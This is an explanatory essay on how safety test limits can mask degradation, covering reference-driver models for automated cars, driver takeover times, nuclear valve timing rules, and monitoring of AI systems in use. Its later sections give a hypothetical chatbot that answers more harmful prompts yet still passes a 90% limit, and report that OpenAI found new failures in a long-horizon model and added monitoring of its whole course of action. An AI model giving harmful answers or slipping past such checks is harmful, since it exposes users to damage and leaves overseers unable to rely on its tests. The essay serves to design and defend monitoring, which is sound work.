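### Two simulated drivers

Where no specific rule applies, an automated car must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The regulation offers two simulated drivers as guidance on which crashes are preventable. Their official names are "performance model 1" and "performance model 2", but "fixed-delay driver" and "anticipating driver" are more descriptive.

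The fixed-delay driver ignores a car in the next lane until the car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of that lane, because cars normally wander by less than this. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and it brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. The brakes take another 0.6 seconds to reach their full deceleration of about 7.6 m/s².

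A car travels 34.5 metres during the 1.15-second delay at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and 41.5 metres at 130 km/h. The gap to a moving car shrinks by less. If the first car is doing 30 m/s and the other is doing 20 m/s, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres during the delay and another 9.5 metres during braking. The fixed-delay driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres when the other car leaves its normal position.

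In the simulations described earlier, de Gelder and Op den Camp interpreted this rule differently and started a 0.6-second delay only when the time to collision fell below 2 seconds.

The anticipating driver brakes in proportion to the risk it predicts. It first checks whether the other car, at its present sideways speed, would reach the automated car's path before the automated car had passed. If so, it compares the gap with two distances. The larger is the distance at which it could still stop with comfortable braking (4 m/s²) if the other car braked hard, and the smaller is the distance at which it would have to brake at 6 m/s². It does not brake while the gap is above the larger distance. As the gap shrinks from the larger distance to the smaller, its braking increases steadily from zero to 4 m/s². If a separate calculation shows that a collision is imminent, it brakes at up to 6 m/s².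 Its reaction time is 0.75 seconds.

The anticipating driver can react very early. Suppose this driver is travelling at 30 m/s and a car in the next lane is 75 metres ahead, travelling at 25 m/s. The two distances are then about 94 and 55 metres. If the other car is 1.5 metres to the side and drifts closer at only 10 centimetres per second, the anticipating driver brakes at about 2 m/s² under the regulation's formulas, even though the time to collision is 15 seconds. The fixed-delay driver would not brake until the gap was less than 10 metres.

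### Replaying 38 near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) compared both simulated drivers with people in real emergencies, apparently for the first time. It used 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. In each near-crash, a slower car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time.

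The researchers reconstructed the movements of both cars, removed the volunteer's braking and kept the volunteer's car at a constant speed until the simulated driver braked. When nobody braked, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | Fixed-delay driver | Anticipating driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Timing compared with the human | – | Later in 27 of 34 | Earlier in 28 of 38 |
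| Median difference | – | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the four events in which the fixed-delay driver did not brake, there was no crash.

Three crashes out of a possible 24 is a rate of 13%, but with so few events the true rate could be from about 3% to 32%. The difference in timing is stronger evidence, because if the fixed-delay driver were no slower than the humans, a result this extreme would occur only about once in 800 such studies.

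In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in a lane 3.5 metres wide. When it leaves the zone of normal wandering, its side is still about 0.5 metres from the lane marking. The fixed-delay driver brakes 1.15 seconds later. By then, the car will be about 10 centimetres over the marking if it moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, and 1.25 metres over if it moves at 1.5 m/s. A human would see that the faster car was swerving and brake sooner, but the fixed-delay driver takes the same time in both cases.

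### Who was in the sample?

The 38 events are not a random sample of dangerous cut-ins. The SHRP2 team found near-crashes mainly by searching the data for harsh braking and swerving. This search misses drivers who saw the danger early and slowed gently, and drivers who never noticed it and were lucky. The sample also excludes events in which distraction played a part and, because the simulated drivers can only brake, events in which the driver steered away. About two thirds of the drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed US drivers. Leaving out crashes probably mattered little, because only three of the initial 685 events were crashes.

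Olleja and colleagues can't be sure of the overall effect, but they believe the drivers in the sample were average or somewhat worse. If so, a competent and careful driver would have braked even earlier. This strengthens the case against the fixed-delay driver and weakens the case against the anticipating driver, whose lead of 0.7 seconds may partly be good driving. But the anticipating driver's reactions are harder to defend in five events where it braked more than 2 seconds before the human, and in one where it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

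Olleja and colleagues also point out that the regulation contains no source or reasoning for the fixed-delay driver's values. Japan's association of car makers has published some background, and according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the values come from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. Such experiments are a reasonable way to measure how fast a skilled person can brake after recognising a danger. They are probably less useful for finding out when a driver in ordinary traffic would recognise that another car is about to cut in, which is where the fixed-delay driver did badly.

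The traffic situations in the regulation have the same weakness. The regulation simplifies a cut-in by assuming that the other car keeps a constant forward and sideways speed, and De Gelder and Op den Camp found no explanation for this. When they simplified real cut-ins from German motorways in the same way, some test results changed, so that a simulated driver could crash in the real version but not in the simplified one, or the reverse.

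### Lax and strict reference drivers

A slow reference driver makes the limit lax, because every crash it fails to avoid counts as unpreventable. In the example above, the fixed-delay driver needed a gap of 21 metres. A careful human who brakes half a second sooner needs only 16 metres. If a car cuts in at 18 metres, the human avoids a crash but the fixed-delay driver does not, so an automated car may crash there and still meet the standard.

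A reference driver that anticipates too much makes the limit unnecessarily strict. Suppose another car drifts a little towards the lane marking, straightens up, and swerves across two seconds later. The reference driver slows down at the first drift and avoids a crash, whereas a careful human would ignore the drift and might crash. The automated car then has to do better than a careful human, although the regulation was meant to require it to match one.

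Olleja and colleagues reasonably worry that a car which brakes whenever the anticipating driver does would annoy its passengers and surprise the traffic behind. But the car only has to avoid the same collisions as the reference driver, not copy the driver's timing. If its computer responds in 0.35 seconds and its brakes can exceed 6 m/s², it can often brake later than the anticipating driver and still stop in time. A strict reference driver is therefore less likely to cause needless braking than it first appears, except in cases like the drifting car, where only an early reaction helps.

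Mattas, Albano and colleagues, who designed the anticipating driver, regard its early braking as a strength. Their 2022 study from the European Commission's research centre, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, compared it with the two models then in the regulation and one proposed by industry. Those three either do nothing or brake hard. Real drivers, the study argues, often slow down gently in advance so that no emergency develops. Anticipating in this way greatly reduced the number of situations that counted as unpreventable. The anticipating driver was also the best of the four at classifying situations from real traffic, so it went into the proposal to amend the regulation.

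However, the researchers were judging their own model, and their data came from everyday motorway traffic, which contains hardly any emergencies. Even in that traffic, the anticipating driver often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking. Both studies therefore found that it reacts to movements most people ignore. They differ on whether the standard should be a typical careful driver or an extremely defensive one. Measuring reaction times can't settle this, because the answer depends on how much safer than humans automated cars should be.

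The regulation doesn't rank the two simulated drivers. Where they disagree, a manufacturer can presumably refer to the more lenient one.

### When urgency shortens the response

Both simulated drivers have a fixed reaction time, but people respond faster when a situation is more urgent. Psychologists often describe this with an evidence-accumulation model, in which a person collects evidence until there is enough to act on:

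dD = v dt + σ dW

D is the evidence collected so far, v is the rate at which it arrives, and the last term adds random noise. A driver decides to brake when D reaches a boundary *a*, which takes a/v seconds on average. Seeing the danger and moving a foot to the pedal adds a fixed time. If the boundary is 1, the fixed time is 0.3 seconds, and evidence from a slowly drifting car arrives at 1 per second, the driver responds after 1.3 seconds on average. If evidence from a swerving car arrives five times as fast, the average falls to 0.5 seconds.

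*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply evidence-accumulation models to traffic. Several comparisons suggest that these models explain response timing better than a fixed delay or a simple threshold does. But they did not consistently beat every alternative, and most of the publications tested them only on the data used to fit them. A model with enough adjustable constants can fit old data well and still predict new situations badly.

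Waymo has developed a reference driver of this kind called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict). NIEON responds when events differ from its predictions, and it responds faster to more surprising events. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering this approach for future reference drivers.

Researchers from Delft University of Technology and Waymo have since built a more general model (Schumann, Engström et al., 2025, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*). It simulates a driver who repeatedly predicts how the next few seconds may unfold. The driver starts with a plan and assumes that others will follow the rules, for instance by staying in their lanes. If another car breaks the rules, the plan fits the situation less and less well, and this mismatch accumulates as surprise. When the surprise reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan,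 which may involve braking, swerving or both.

This design could avoid the main faults of both simulated drivers in the regulation. The driver's response depends on how surprising a movement is, so it does not brake for a small drift but responds quickly to a fast swerve. The model also includes limits on perception. In one simulation, the car ahead braked hard at 15 m/s and the driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, because at first the car's image was growing too slowly to notice.

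The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses the centre line. They then used the same settings for a third situation, in which a car pulls out at an intersection without giving way. The model reproduced many of the human responses in all three. The intersection result is the best evidence because the researchers did not adjust the settings to fit it. None of the three situations is a motorway cut-in, so the model would need a test like the one with the 38 near-crashes before a regulator could use it for cut-ins.

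A regulator would also find the newer model harder to check. An inspector can verify the fixed-delay driver's 1.15 seconds with a stopwatch and a calculator, but the newer model depends on many settings and on random samples of possible futures. A company that helped design the model may later have to pass a test based on it. Nuclear regulators faced a similar choice between prescribed inputs and best-estimate programs. As in that case, a realistic model needs published settings and independent validation to be trustworthy.

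### How long does a human need to take over?

When an automated system under Regulation 157 reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, which is a visual warning, combined with a sound or a vibration, for the driver to take over. The system keeps driving meanwhile, and the warning must intensify within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before it begins. In a severe failure it may begin immediately.

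The regulation requires a car that knows of a coming obstacle, such as the end of the motorway, to warn the driver early enough that it could still stop in time if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in the 10 seconds allowed for a response. Braking at 4 m/s², normally the most it should use for such a stop, takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the warning has to come at least 524 metres before the obstacle. Here the engineer starts with the response time and calculates how early the warning must be, instead of the other way round.

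The 10-second wait is conservative about the risk of stopping a car in motorway traffic when the driver was about to respond, but less conservative about the risk of leaving a system in control after it has detected that it can't continue. The exception for severe failures reduces that second risk.

The average takeover time is a poor basis for such a limit. Nobody can respond in much less than a second, but a driver absorbed in a film may take many seconds, so the distribution has a long tail of slow responses. Suppose, for illustration, that takeover times are log-normal, with a median of 3 seconds and a 95th percentile of 8 seconds.

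| Time allowed | What it covers | Late drivers per 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 seconds | The average | 383 |
| 6.4 seconds | 90th percentile | 100 |
| 8 seconds | 95th percentile | 50 |
| 10 seconds | About the 98th percentile | 22 |
| 12 seconds | 99th percentile | 10 |
| 18.9 seconds | 99.9th percentile | 1 |

A limit at the average would be too short for more than a third of the demands. The right percentile depends on what happens when a driver is late. Suppose a fleet issues a million demands a year and allows 10 seconds, and about 22,000 drivers are late. If the cars then stop by themselves and one stop in 1,000 leads to a crash, there will be about 22 crashes. If the cars cannot stop by themselves and one late takeover in ten leads to a crash, there will be about 2,200. Cutting that to 22 through longer warnings alone would require allowing about 24 seconds, which would cover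 99.98% of demands. The 95th or 98th percentile may therefore be enough for a car with a reliable automatic stop, but it is much too low for a car without one.

Such high percentiles are hard to measure. By the zero-failure formula, a 95/95 bound takes only 59 drivers, but a bound on the 99.98th percentile with the same confidence takes nearly 15,000. Each driver should count only once, because someone who is slow the first time will probably be slow again. Volunteers who know a demand is coming may also respond faster than someone who has been riding along for an hour.

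To reduce the longest response times, the regulation requires the system to monitor the driver for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. The system must give a warning if it can't confirm at least two of these signs within 30 seconds. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the system issues a transition demand. If the driver has lost consciousness, another 10 seconds can pass before the car begins to stop, which brings the total delay to 55 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 2 kilometres in that time.

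A driver who responds in time may still drive badly. Under the regulation, a driver can take over by holding the wheel while the system confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. But *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that reaction time and eyes on the road only weakly predict how well someone controls the car afterwards. In one earlier study, researchers used physiological measurements and other data to try to distinguish good from bad control within the first 3 seconds, with only moderate success.

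Sun and colleagues built a model that uses a driver's first steering and pedal movements to estimate the driver's uncertainty, sensitivity to approaching objects and delay in responding. It updates these estimates continuously and predicts what the driver will do next. In tests with 41 drivers, it recognised more of the dangerous takeovers, and recognised them earlier, than versions that did not adapt. A car with such a model could help a struggling driver instead of handing over completely as soon as it detects hands on the wheel. A simpler remedy for an approval test would be to add a second requirement to the time limit, such as keeping the car steady in its lane for several seconds after the driver takes over.

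## Does an overly conservative limit hide degradation?

Nuclear plants time their valves as well as their sensors. Many valves must close in an accident, for example to stop water escaping through a broken pipe, so staff regularly close them and measure how long they take. Suppose a valve normally closes in 5 seconds, but the safety analysts cautiously assumed 60 seconds and found that the plant would still be safe. If the plant adopts 60 seconds as its test limit, the valve can slow to 30 seconds and still pass.

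Here, as it could with the pressure switch, a cautious analysis leads to a lax test. The argument against the 60-second limit has four premises:

1. A periodic test should reveal changes in the equipment as well as confirm that it still meets the safety requirement.
2. A limit taken from a worst-case analysis can be far from normal performance.
3. Equipment can therefore change a great deal and still pass.
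4. The change may come from a fault that will grow, or that would matter more under harder conditions than those of the test.

The conclusion is that the limit should be close to the reference value, which for this valve is 5 seconds.

Suppose a fault slows the valve by 20% between one quarterly test and the next. The table compares the 60-second limit with a limit 50% above the reference value.

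| Months since the reference test | Closing time (seconds) | Limit of 60 seconds | Limit of 7.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | Pass | Pass |
| 6 | 7.2 | Pass | Pass |
| 9 | 8.6 | Pass | Fail |
| 30 | 31.0 | Pass | Fail |
| 39 | 53.5 | Pass | Fail |
| 42 | 64.2 | Fail | Fail |

The valve becomes slower than 60 seconds after about 41 months, but nobody finds out until the test at 42 months, so the plant runs for a few weeks with a valve that no longer meets the safety analysis. With the 7.5-second limit, the fault is found more than two and a half years earlier. A test limit equal to the safety requirement gives no warning, because a valve that fails the test is already too slow.

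### The US regulator's rule for valves

The clearest official statement of this argument is Position 5 in NRC's *Guidance on Developing Acceptable Inservice Testing Programs* (1989), better known as Generic Letter 89-04. US plants had to follow an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code that required a time limit for every power-operated valve. But the code gave no method for choosing the limit or relating it to the safety analysis.

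The NRC told operators to start from the valve's closing or opening time when they knew it was in good condition. They should then add a reasonable deviation, which depends on the size and type of the valve and on its actuator, the motor or air cylinder that moves it. The deviation should be wide enough that ordinary variation doesn't fail a healthy valve, but narrow enough that staff act on a valve that may not do its job. If the safety analysis requires a shorter time, that time becomes the limit. In effect, the rule is:

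limit = the smaller of (reference time + reasonable deviation) and (safety-analysis time)

With a deviation of 50%, the limit for the 5-second valve is 7.5 seconds if the safety analysis allows 60 seconds, and 6 seconds if it allows only 6. The analysis can make the limit stricter but never more lenient. According to the NRC, the purpose is to correct a degraded valve before it becomes likely to fail when the plant needs it.

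Generic Letter 89-04 did not give a number for a "reasonable" deviation, and operators asked for one at four public meetings in June 1989. *Minutes of the Public Meetings on Generic Letter 89-04* (Sniezek, 1989) gives the staff's answers. The staff would not name a figure because it depends on the valve and its surroundings. They told operators to use their best judgement and document their reasons, and said that a fixed multiple of the reference time might be acceptable. They said the limit should be the point at which the operator "seriously questions" whether the valve still works.

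In its 2020 guidance, the NRC repeated Position 5 almost word for word and added that operators should not base the limit solely on the safety analysis. The current edition of *Guidelines for Inservice Testing at Nuclear Power Plants* (Hansing, 2025) keeps that guidance, with updates. ASME, however, replaced the quarterly timing of motor-operated valves with less frequent exercise and periodic diagnostic tests, because timing had missed important faults. Plants still time air-operated valves every quarter and periodically assess the most important ones more fully.

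### Must a test detect change?

Some operators rejected the first premise. They reasoned that a valve that closes in 10 seconds can do its job if the safety analysis allows 60. At the 1989 meetings, an engineer from Duke Power objected that plants would have to declare working components inoperable, and one from Consolidated Edison asked why the limits in the safety analysis were not good enough.

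The NRC staff replied that the two kinds of limit have different purposes. The limits in a plant's licence are meant to ensure that whole systems act in time during an accident, and the ASME code that each component stays in working order. This is a good answer, because operators who only wanted to confirm that the 60-second limit was met would learn very little by timing a 5-second valve every three months.

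The operators had a stronger argument about the consequences. Under the letter, staff must declare a valve inoperable as soon as they see that it has exceeded its limit, whereas the ASME code had allowed them 24 hours first. That declaration starts a time limit in the licence, after which the plant may have to shut down. An engineer from Florida Power & Light pointed out that a valve that exceeds the stricter limit has not necessarily failed, only become more likely to fail, so the 24 hours made even more sense than before. Others expected needless paperwork and worse availability statistics.

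The staff did not change their position, but as Sniezek recorded, they let operators analyse the valve after declaring it inoperable. If the analysis clearly shows that the valve can still do its job, the analysis may count as the required corrective action. An operator may even raise the limit this way, but should find out why the valve slowed down, not just note that the new time is below the one in the safety analysis.

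### How much of the change is noise?

A tight limit can trigger extra testing over insignificant changes. In an example from the same NRC letter, a valve takes 1.49 seconds in one test and 1.51 seconds in the next. The code let staff round to the nearest second, so they would record 1 second and then 2. The code also required monthly tests after an increase of 50% or more, so the plant would have to test a healthy valve every month because of a 0.02-second difference.

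For valves that normally take 2 seconds or less, the NRC let operators drop this comparison and use a fixed limit of 2 seconds. That stopped the false alarms, but the limit could again mask degradation, since a valve that normally closes in 0.1 seconds could take almost 20 times as long and still pass. In 2020 the NRC noted that the 2-second limit dated from the days of stopwatches and recommended that plants reconsider whether it is still appropriate. Most of the noise came from the person holding the stopwatch, and plants can now time valves to the millisecond, so a tighter limit is possible.

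An engineer at the utility PP&L raised a more difficult case. Valves with an alternating-current motor fail if they slow by more than about 10%, so one that normally takes 15 seconds to close will stop working at about 16.5. But the error in measuring the time might be 2 seconds. If that error is two standard deviations, a limit of 16.5 seconds would fail a healthy valve in about 7% of tests, and would still pass half of the valves that are about to fail. The staff replied that nothing in the code prevented more accurate timing. They also agreed that the closing time of such a valve probably won't change much before it fails, which is a more serious problem than measurement error.

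Better instruments don't help when the equipment itself varies. Some plants test check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, by moving the disc inside with a lever. The ASME code used to require that the force needed to start the disc moving stay within 50% of a reference value. But the lever's pin passes through a seal whose friction changes with wear, tightening and maintenance, and operators could not find a reference value that stayed valid. After many requests for exemptions, ASME dropped the 50% rule in 2000 and let operators set their own criteria based on the valve's design and history.

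Needless repairs are a safety problem as well as an expense. The NRC warns that leakage limits that are too low can lead to unnecessary repairs, and that taking a valve apart raises the risk that staff will reassemble it incorrectly. A very tight limit could therefore lead to faults in valves that had none.

This is a good reason to measure normal variation before choosing a limit, but it does little to justify the 60-second limit. Neither stopping the stopwatch late nor a tight seal would raise a healthy valve's measured time from 5 seconds to 30.

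### Is it enough to watch the trend?

An engineer who plotted the closing times in the table above would notice the fault long before the valve reached 60 seconds, so the acceptance limit hardly matters for detecting degradation if somebody checks the results for trends. The NRC's *Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance* (Generic Letter 89-10, 1989) suggested that plants do this for their motor-operated valves at least every two years. The valve in the table would take about 21 seconds to close by then, so plants would find the fault later than with the 7.5-second limit, but still in good time.

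The weakness is that someone has to decide when a trend calls for action. A busy engineer can put the decision off if the plant has no rule, and a rule is itself a limit on change that can be badly chosen. The old ASME code compared each result with the previous one and required more frequent tests after an increase of 50% for valves that took up to 10 seconds, or 25% for slower valves. The time for the valve in the table rises by 20% at each test, so it would never trigger the rule. A program can likewise decline through a series of updates that are each too small to trigger such a rule. The NRC called comparison with a reference value acceptable and "possibly better".

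Measurements must also be comparable to show a trend. The staff preferred plants to use the same set of instruments for every test of a component, since switching gauges can make the equipment appear to have changed or hide a real change.

### Faults that no limit on closing time can reveal

Plants usually timed motor-operated valves while the pipes had no pressure or flow. In Generic Letter 89-10, the NRC concluded that such tests were useful but could not by themselves show that a valve would work in an accident. The reason becomes clear from the force that the motor must supply. Richardson (1993), in *Guidance for Inspections of Programs in Response to Generic Letter 89-10*, gave inspectors the industry's most common equation for closing a gate valve, which blocks the pipe with a sliding disc:

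required thrust = (F × ΔP × A) + (P × S) + K

F is the valve factor, which mainly reflects the friction between the disc and its seat. ΔP is the pressure difference across the disc, A is the disc's area, P is the system pressure, S is the cross-sectional area of the stem that pushes the disc, and K is the friction from the packing that seals the stem.

Suppose the disc has an area of 50 square inches and the stem one of 3, the packing friction is 1,500 pounds, and both pressures in an accident are 1,000 pounds per square inch. With a valve factor of 0.3, the motor has to supply 15,000 + 3,000 + 1,500 = 19,500 pounds. With a factor of 0.5, it has to supply 29,500. A motor that can deliver 24,000 pounds will close the first valve and stall on the second. In a test without pressure, only the packing friction remains, so both valves need just 1,500 pounds. They may well close in the same time,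 in which case no limit on closing time would distinguish them, however close it is to the reference value.

According to Richardson, a factor of 0.3 was unrealistic for larger gate valves closing against the rush of water or steam from a broken pipe, and test data indicated 0.4 to 0.6. Operators then tested a large number of valves, many of them under pressure and flow. NRC's *Periodic Verification of Design-Basis Capability of Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valves* (1996) reported that some valves failed these tests, and that others worked in the tests but, according to the analysis, might not have worked in an accident. The thrust a gate valve needs can also increase with use until it levels off.

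Testing every valve at full flow was also a poor solution, because such tests damaged some valves. One approach the NRC accepted was to measure the motor's thrust and torque about every five years and require a margin above what the valve needs in an accident, with an allowance for ageing. If the thrust in the example falls from 24,000 to 20,000 pounds, measuring it reveals the 17% loss, while the closing time without load may barely change.

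Richardson's memo also gives a warning similar to the masking argument. Reviews of the conditions a valve must face "should not yield overly conservative bounding values", because engineers use the results to find weak valves and calculate margins. If they exaggerate the pressure, a sound valve may appear weak. But the warning is about the inputs to a calculation, not the limit in a test. Richardson also asked operators to correct friction values that were too optimistic, so the aim was to make values realistic, whether they had been too conservative or too optimistic.

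If the disc of a check valve breaks off, water flows forward at least as easily as before, so a forward-flow test gives a perfect result. Plants therefore have to test check valves in both directions, even those with a safety function in only one.

These cases support the premise that a hidden fault may matter under harder conditions, but they weaken the conclusion that a tighter limit would reveal it. The NRC later wrote that reliance on stroke timing had left deficiencies undetected for an extended period. A tighter time limit would still have missed many of them, so the plants needed to measure something other than stroke time.

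### Two limits instead of one

The four premises also don't quite establish the conclusion. They justify investigating a large change, but a valve that needs investigation has not necessarily failed. A plant can therefore use two limits, one near the reference value that triggers an investigation and another further out at which the valve counts as failed. The test band and failure point of the Grand Gulf switch work this way.

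The NRC staff suggested such an arrangement during the argument about the 24 hours. An operator could propose an "alert time" below the limiting time. If a valve exceeded only the alert time, the operator would have 24 hours to evaluate it before declaring it inoperable. This addresses most of the operators' complaint, because a false alarm would then lead to a day's work instead of immediately starting the time limit for a shutdown.

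How far apart should the two limits be? Suppose a fault multiplies the closing time by *g* between tests, and the plant wants *k* test intervals to pass between the investigation limit and the failure limit. Then:

investigation limit = failure limit / gᵏ

If a plant tests a valve every quarter and wants a year for repairs, the valve must take at least five quarters to go from the investigation limit to the failure limit, because up to one quarter can pass before a test detects the problem. If the failure limit is 60 seconds and the fault increases the valve's time by 20% per quarter, the investigation limit can be as high as 60/1.2⁵, or 24 seconds. If the time doubles every quarter, the highest limit is 60/2⁵, or 1.9 seconds. That is less than the valve's normal 5 seconds, so no limit could give a year's warning, and the plant would have to test more often or repair faster.

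An investigation limit far from the reference value is acceptable when engineers know that faults grow slowly. They usually don't know this in advance, which is the best reason to investigate early. The failure limit should also be stricter than 60 seconds, because the valve may get slower before the next test.

When there are two limits, people may come to treat the first one as optional. Position 5 avoids this by attaching a serious consequence to a single tight limit. A plant with two limits needs a deadline for the investigation and a person responsible for it.

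### A chatbot that passes at 93%

Suppose a chatbot refused 98% of 1,000 harmful prompts at release, and a later version refuses 93%. The later version passes an acceptance limit of 90%, even though it answers 70 harmful prompts instead of 20, three and a half times as many. It could answer 100, five times the original number, and still pass.

The fall is much too large to be chance. Even if the two tests used separate samples of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be:

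√(0.98 × 0.02/1,000 + 0.93 × 0.07/1,000) = 0.0092

The standard error of the difference is 0.92 percentage points, so a fall of 5 points is more than five standard errors. If the two versions were equally safe, a difference this large would occur less than once in ten million comparisons. The 95% interval for the true fall is about 3.2 to 6.8 points.

With two limits, the developer might investigate if the refusal rate falls by more than 1.3 percentage points, and withdraw the chatbot if the rate drops below 90%. A fall of 1.3 points is about two standard errors when both versions refuse 98%. The version at 93% would stay in use while someone looks for the cause. Whether 90% is low enough to justify withdrawal, or is far too low a limit, is a separate judgement about harm.

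False alarms are a weaker objection for AI systems than for nuclear plants, because AI tests are easy to repeat and don't require taking anything apart. The objection that a test may miss a fault no matter where the limit is set is stronger for AI, because people use a chatbot in many more ways than a plant uses a valve.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new kinds of failure that staff saw during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures, so stricter limits on those tests would probably not have helped. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

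Medical researchers have proposed a method similar to testing valves with flow. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to test how sensitive programs that find lung nodules in CT scans are to changes in the scan settings, by altering the scans according to the physics of the scanner. A hospital could use such a method to look for weaknesses before it changes its scanner or settings.

### Alarms for AI in use

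Hospitals have to watch for degradation even if nobody changes the program, because patients, equipment and medical practice change. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues, who found degradation over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. This suggests that a hospital should not assume stable performance, although the figure is not an estimate for medical programs in particular.

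A common alarm for gradual change is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up small pieces of evidence instead of judging each result separately:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *w*)

Suppose the chatbot's normal rate of harmful answers is 2% and the developer wants to detect a doubling to 4%. The evidence *w* is the logarithm of how much more likely each result is at 4% than at 2%. A harmful answer adds ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.69, and a refusal adds ln(0.96/0.98), or −0.02. The total stays near zero while the chatbot works normally and climbs when harmful answers come too often. The developer might raise an alarm when the total reaches 4.

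| True rate of harmful answers | Average number of requests before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 2% (normal) | about 10,000 |
| 4% | about 400 |
| 7% | about 130 |

If reviewers check 20 harmful requests a day, they detect the fall to 93% in about a week and a doubling in about three weeks. A false alarm occurs less than once a year. With the 90% limit, they would never detect either change.

*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) demonstrates the method on a program's sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds. The chart dipped during a temporary fall in sensitivity and then recovered. After a later, lasting fall, it left the acceptable range and did not return. This distinction is useful because a hospital that reacted to every dip would keep interrupting a program that works.

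But a CUSUM can hide changes too, because its designer has to choose the size of the change it should detect. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation study, used charts designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a program reports a finding. If the program normally reports a finding in 10% of scans, doubling the odds raises that to about 18%. The chart's running total then tends to fall back towards zero as long as the true rate is below about 14%, so a lasting rise to 13% could go unnoticed for a long time. The chosen size acts as a limit on acceptable change, so whoever chooses a doubling should be able to explain why a smaller change doesn't matter.

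### When nobody knows the right answer

An alarm based on errors works only if someone knows which results were wrong. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of detection methods, describes such alarms as clear and direct but better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring, because hospitals often lack the correct answers. When a program predicts hospital admissions, for example, it may take months to learn whether a prediction was right.

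One alternative is to monitor a model's input data. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services in Israel, which uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients are likely to need hospital care, so that nurses can contact them first. Clalit's alarm checks each input for shifts in its distribution. In mid-2023 it flagged the results of a blood test for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase.

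Clalit then ran the model on past data at three-month intervals, from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shifted values. The shift apparently made little difference to the final scores, because the model gave this blood test little weight. The case shows that an input alarm can find a real change in a working system, but not that it prevented a loss of accuracy. A limit on the model's accuracy would probably have missed the shift, and a similar shift in a more important input could have done real damage. But an alarm on every input will also flag many changes that don't matter.

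Some hospitals may use a second AI model to judge the first, but the judge's own scoring can drift. Suppose a program writes up doctors' consultations and an AI judge scores its notes. Clinicians might find more and more notes without follow-up instructions while the judge's scores hold steady. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes this problem and proposes using a CUSUM to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge in random audits. After an alarm, the hospital would have to examine the judge, the program and the mix of patients, because a change in any of them could have caused it.

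Random audits become more important as people hand over more of the work. When radiologists and a program both read an X-ray, their disagreements provide a constant check. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this check disappears once the program reports normal X-rays on its own, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of them. The sample has to be large, because if the program misses something in one "normal" X-ray out of 1,000, an audit of 300 has only a 26% chance of including a missed case.

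Two-level limits also appear in work on medical AI. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, with an investigation before any retraining. *AEGIS*, a system for supervising medical AI after approval, applies the idea to a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A version with sensitivity below 66% goes to clinical review, and one below 65% is unacceptable. A separate alarm responds to large changes in the input data.

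The researchers tested AEGIS on public data from 4,067 patients, not in a hospital. The two limits are probably too close together to be useful. Even if all 4,067 patients had sepsis, the sampling error in the sensitivity would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Only patients with sepsis count towards sensitivity, so the actual error is larger. A model that declines by a few points would most likely skip the review band and be rejected. A warning limit several points higher would give clinicians time to find the cause.

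## How regulators justify a particular number

Regulators need a reason to set the limit for the sepsis model near 65% sensitivity rather than at 80%. Sometimes they can derive such a number from physics, as with the 2,200 °F limit for fuel cladding, or from how equipment performs in good condition, as with a valve. Neither method can determine how much harm a new product should be allowed to do to people. For that, regulators argue from the risk people already tolerate, what patients need, how well humans do the same job, or the results of a cautious first stage.

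### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

Aircraft designers must show that any failure condition that could destroy the aircraft will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. EASA, the European aviation regulator, explains where this figure comes from in its guidance on aircraft systems, AMC 25.1309. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
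2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these, or one per 10 million hours, and a new design should do no worse.
3. Nobody can check that total until they have analysed every system together. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share.

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

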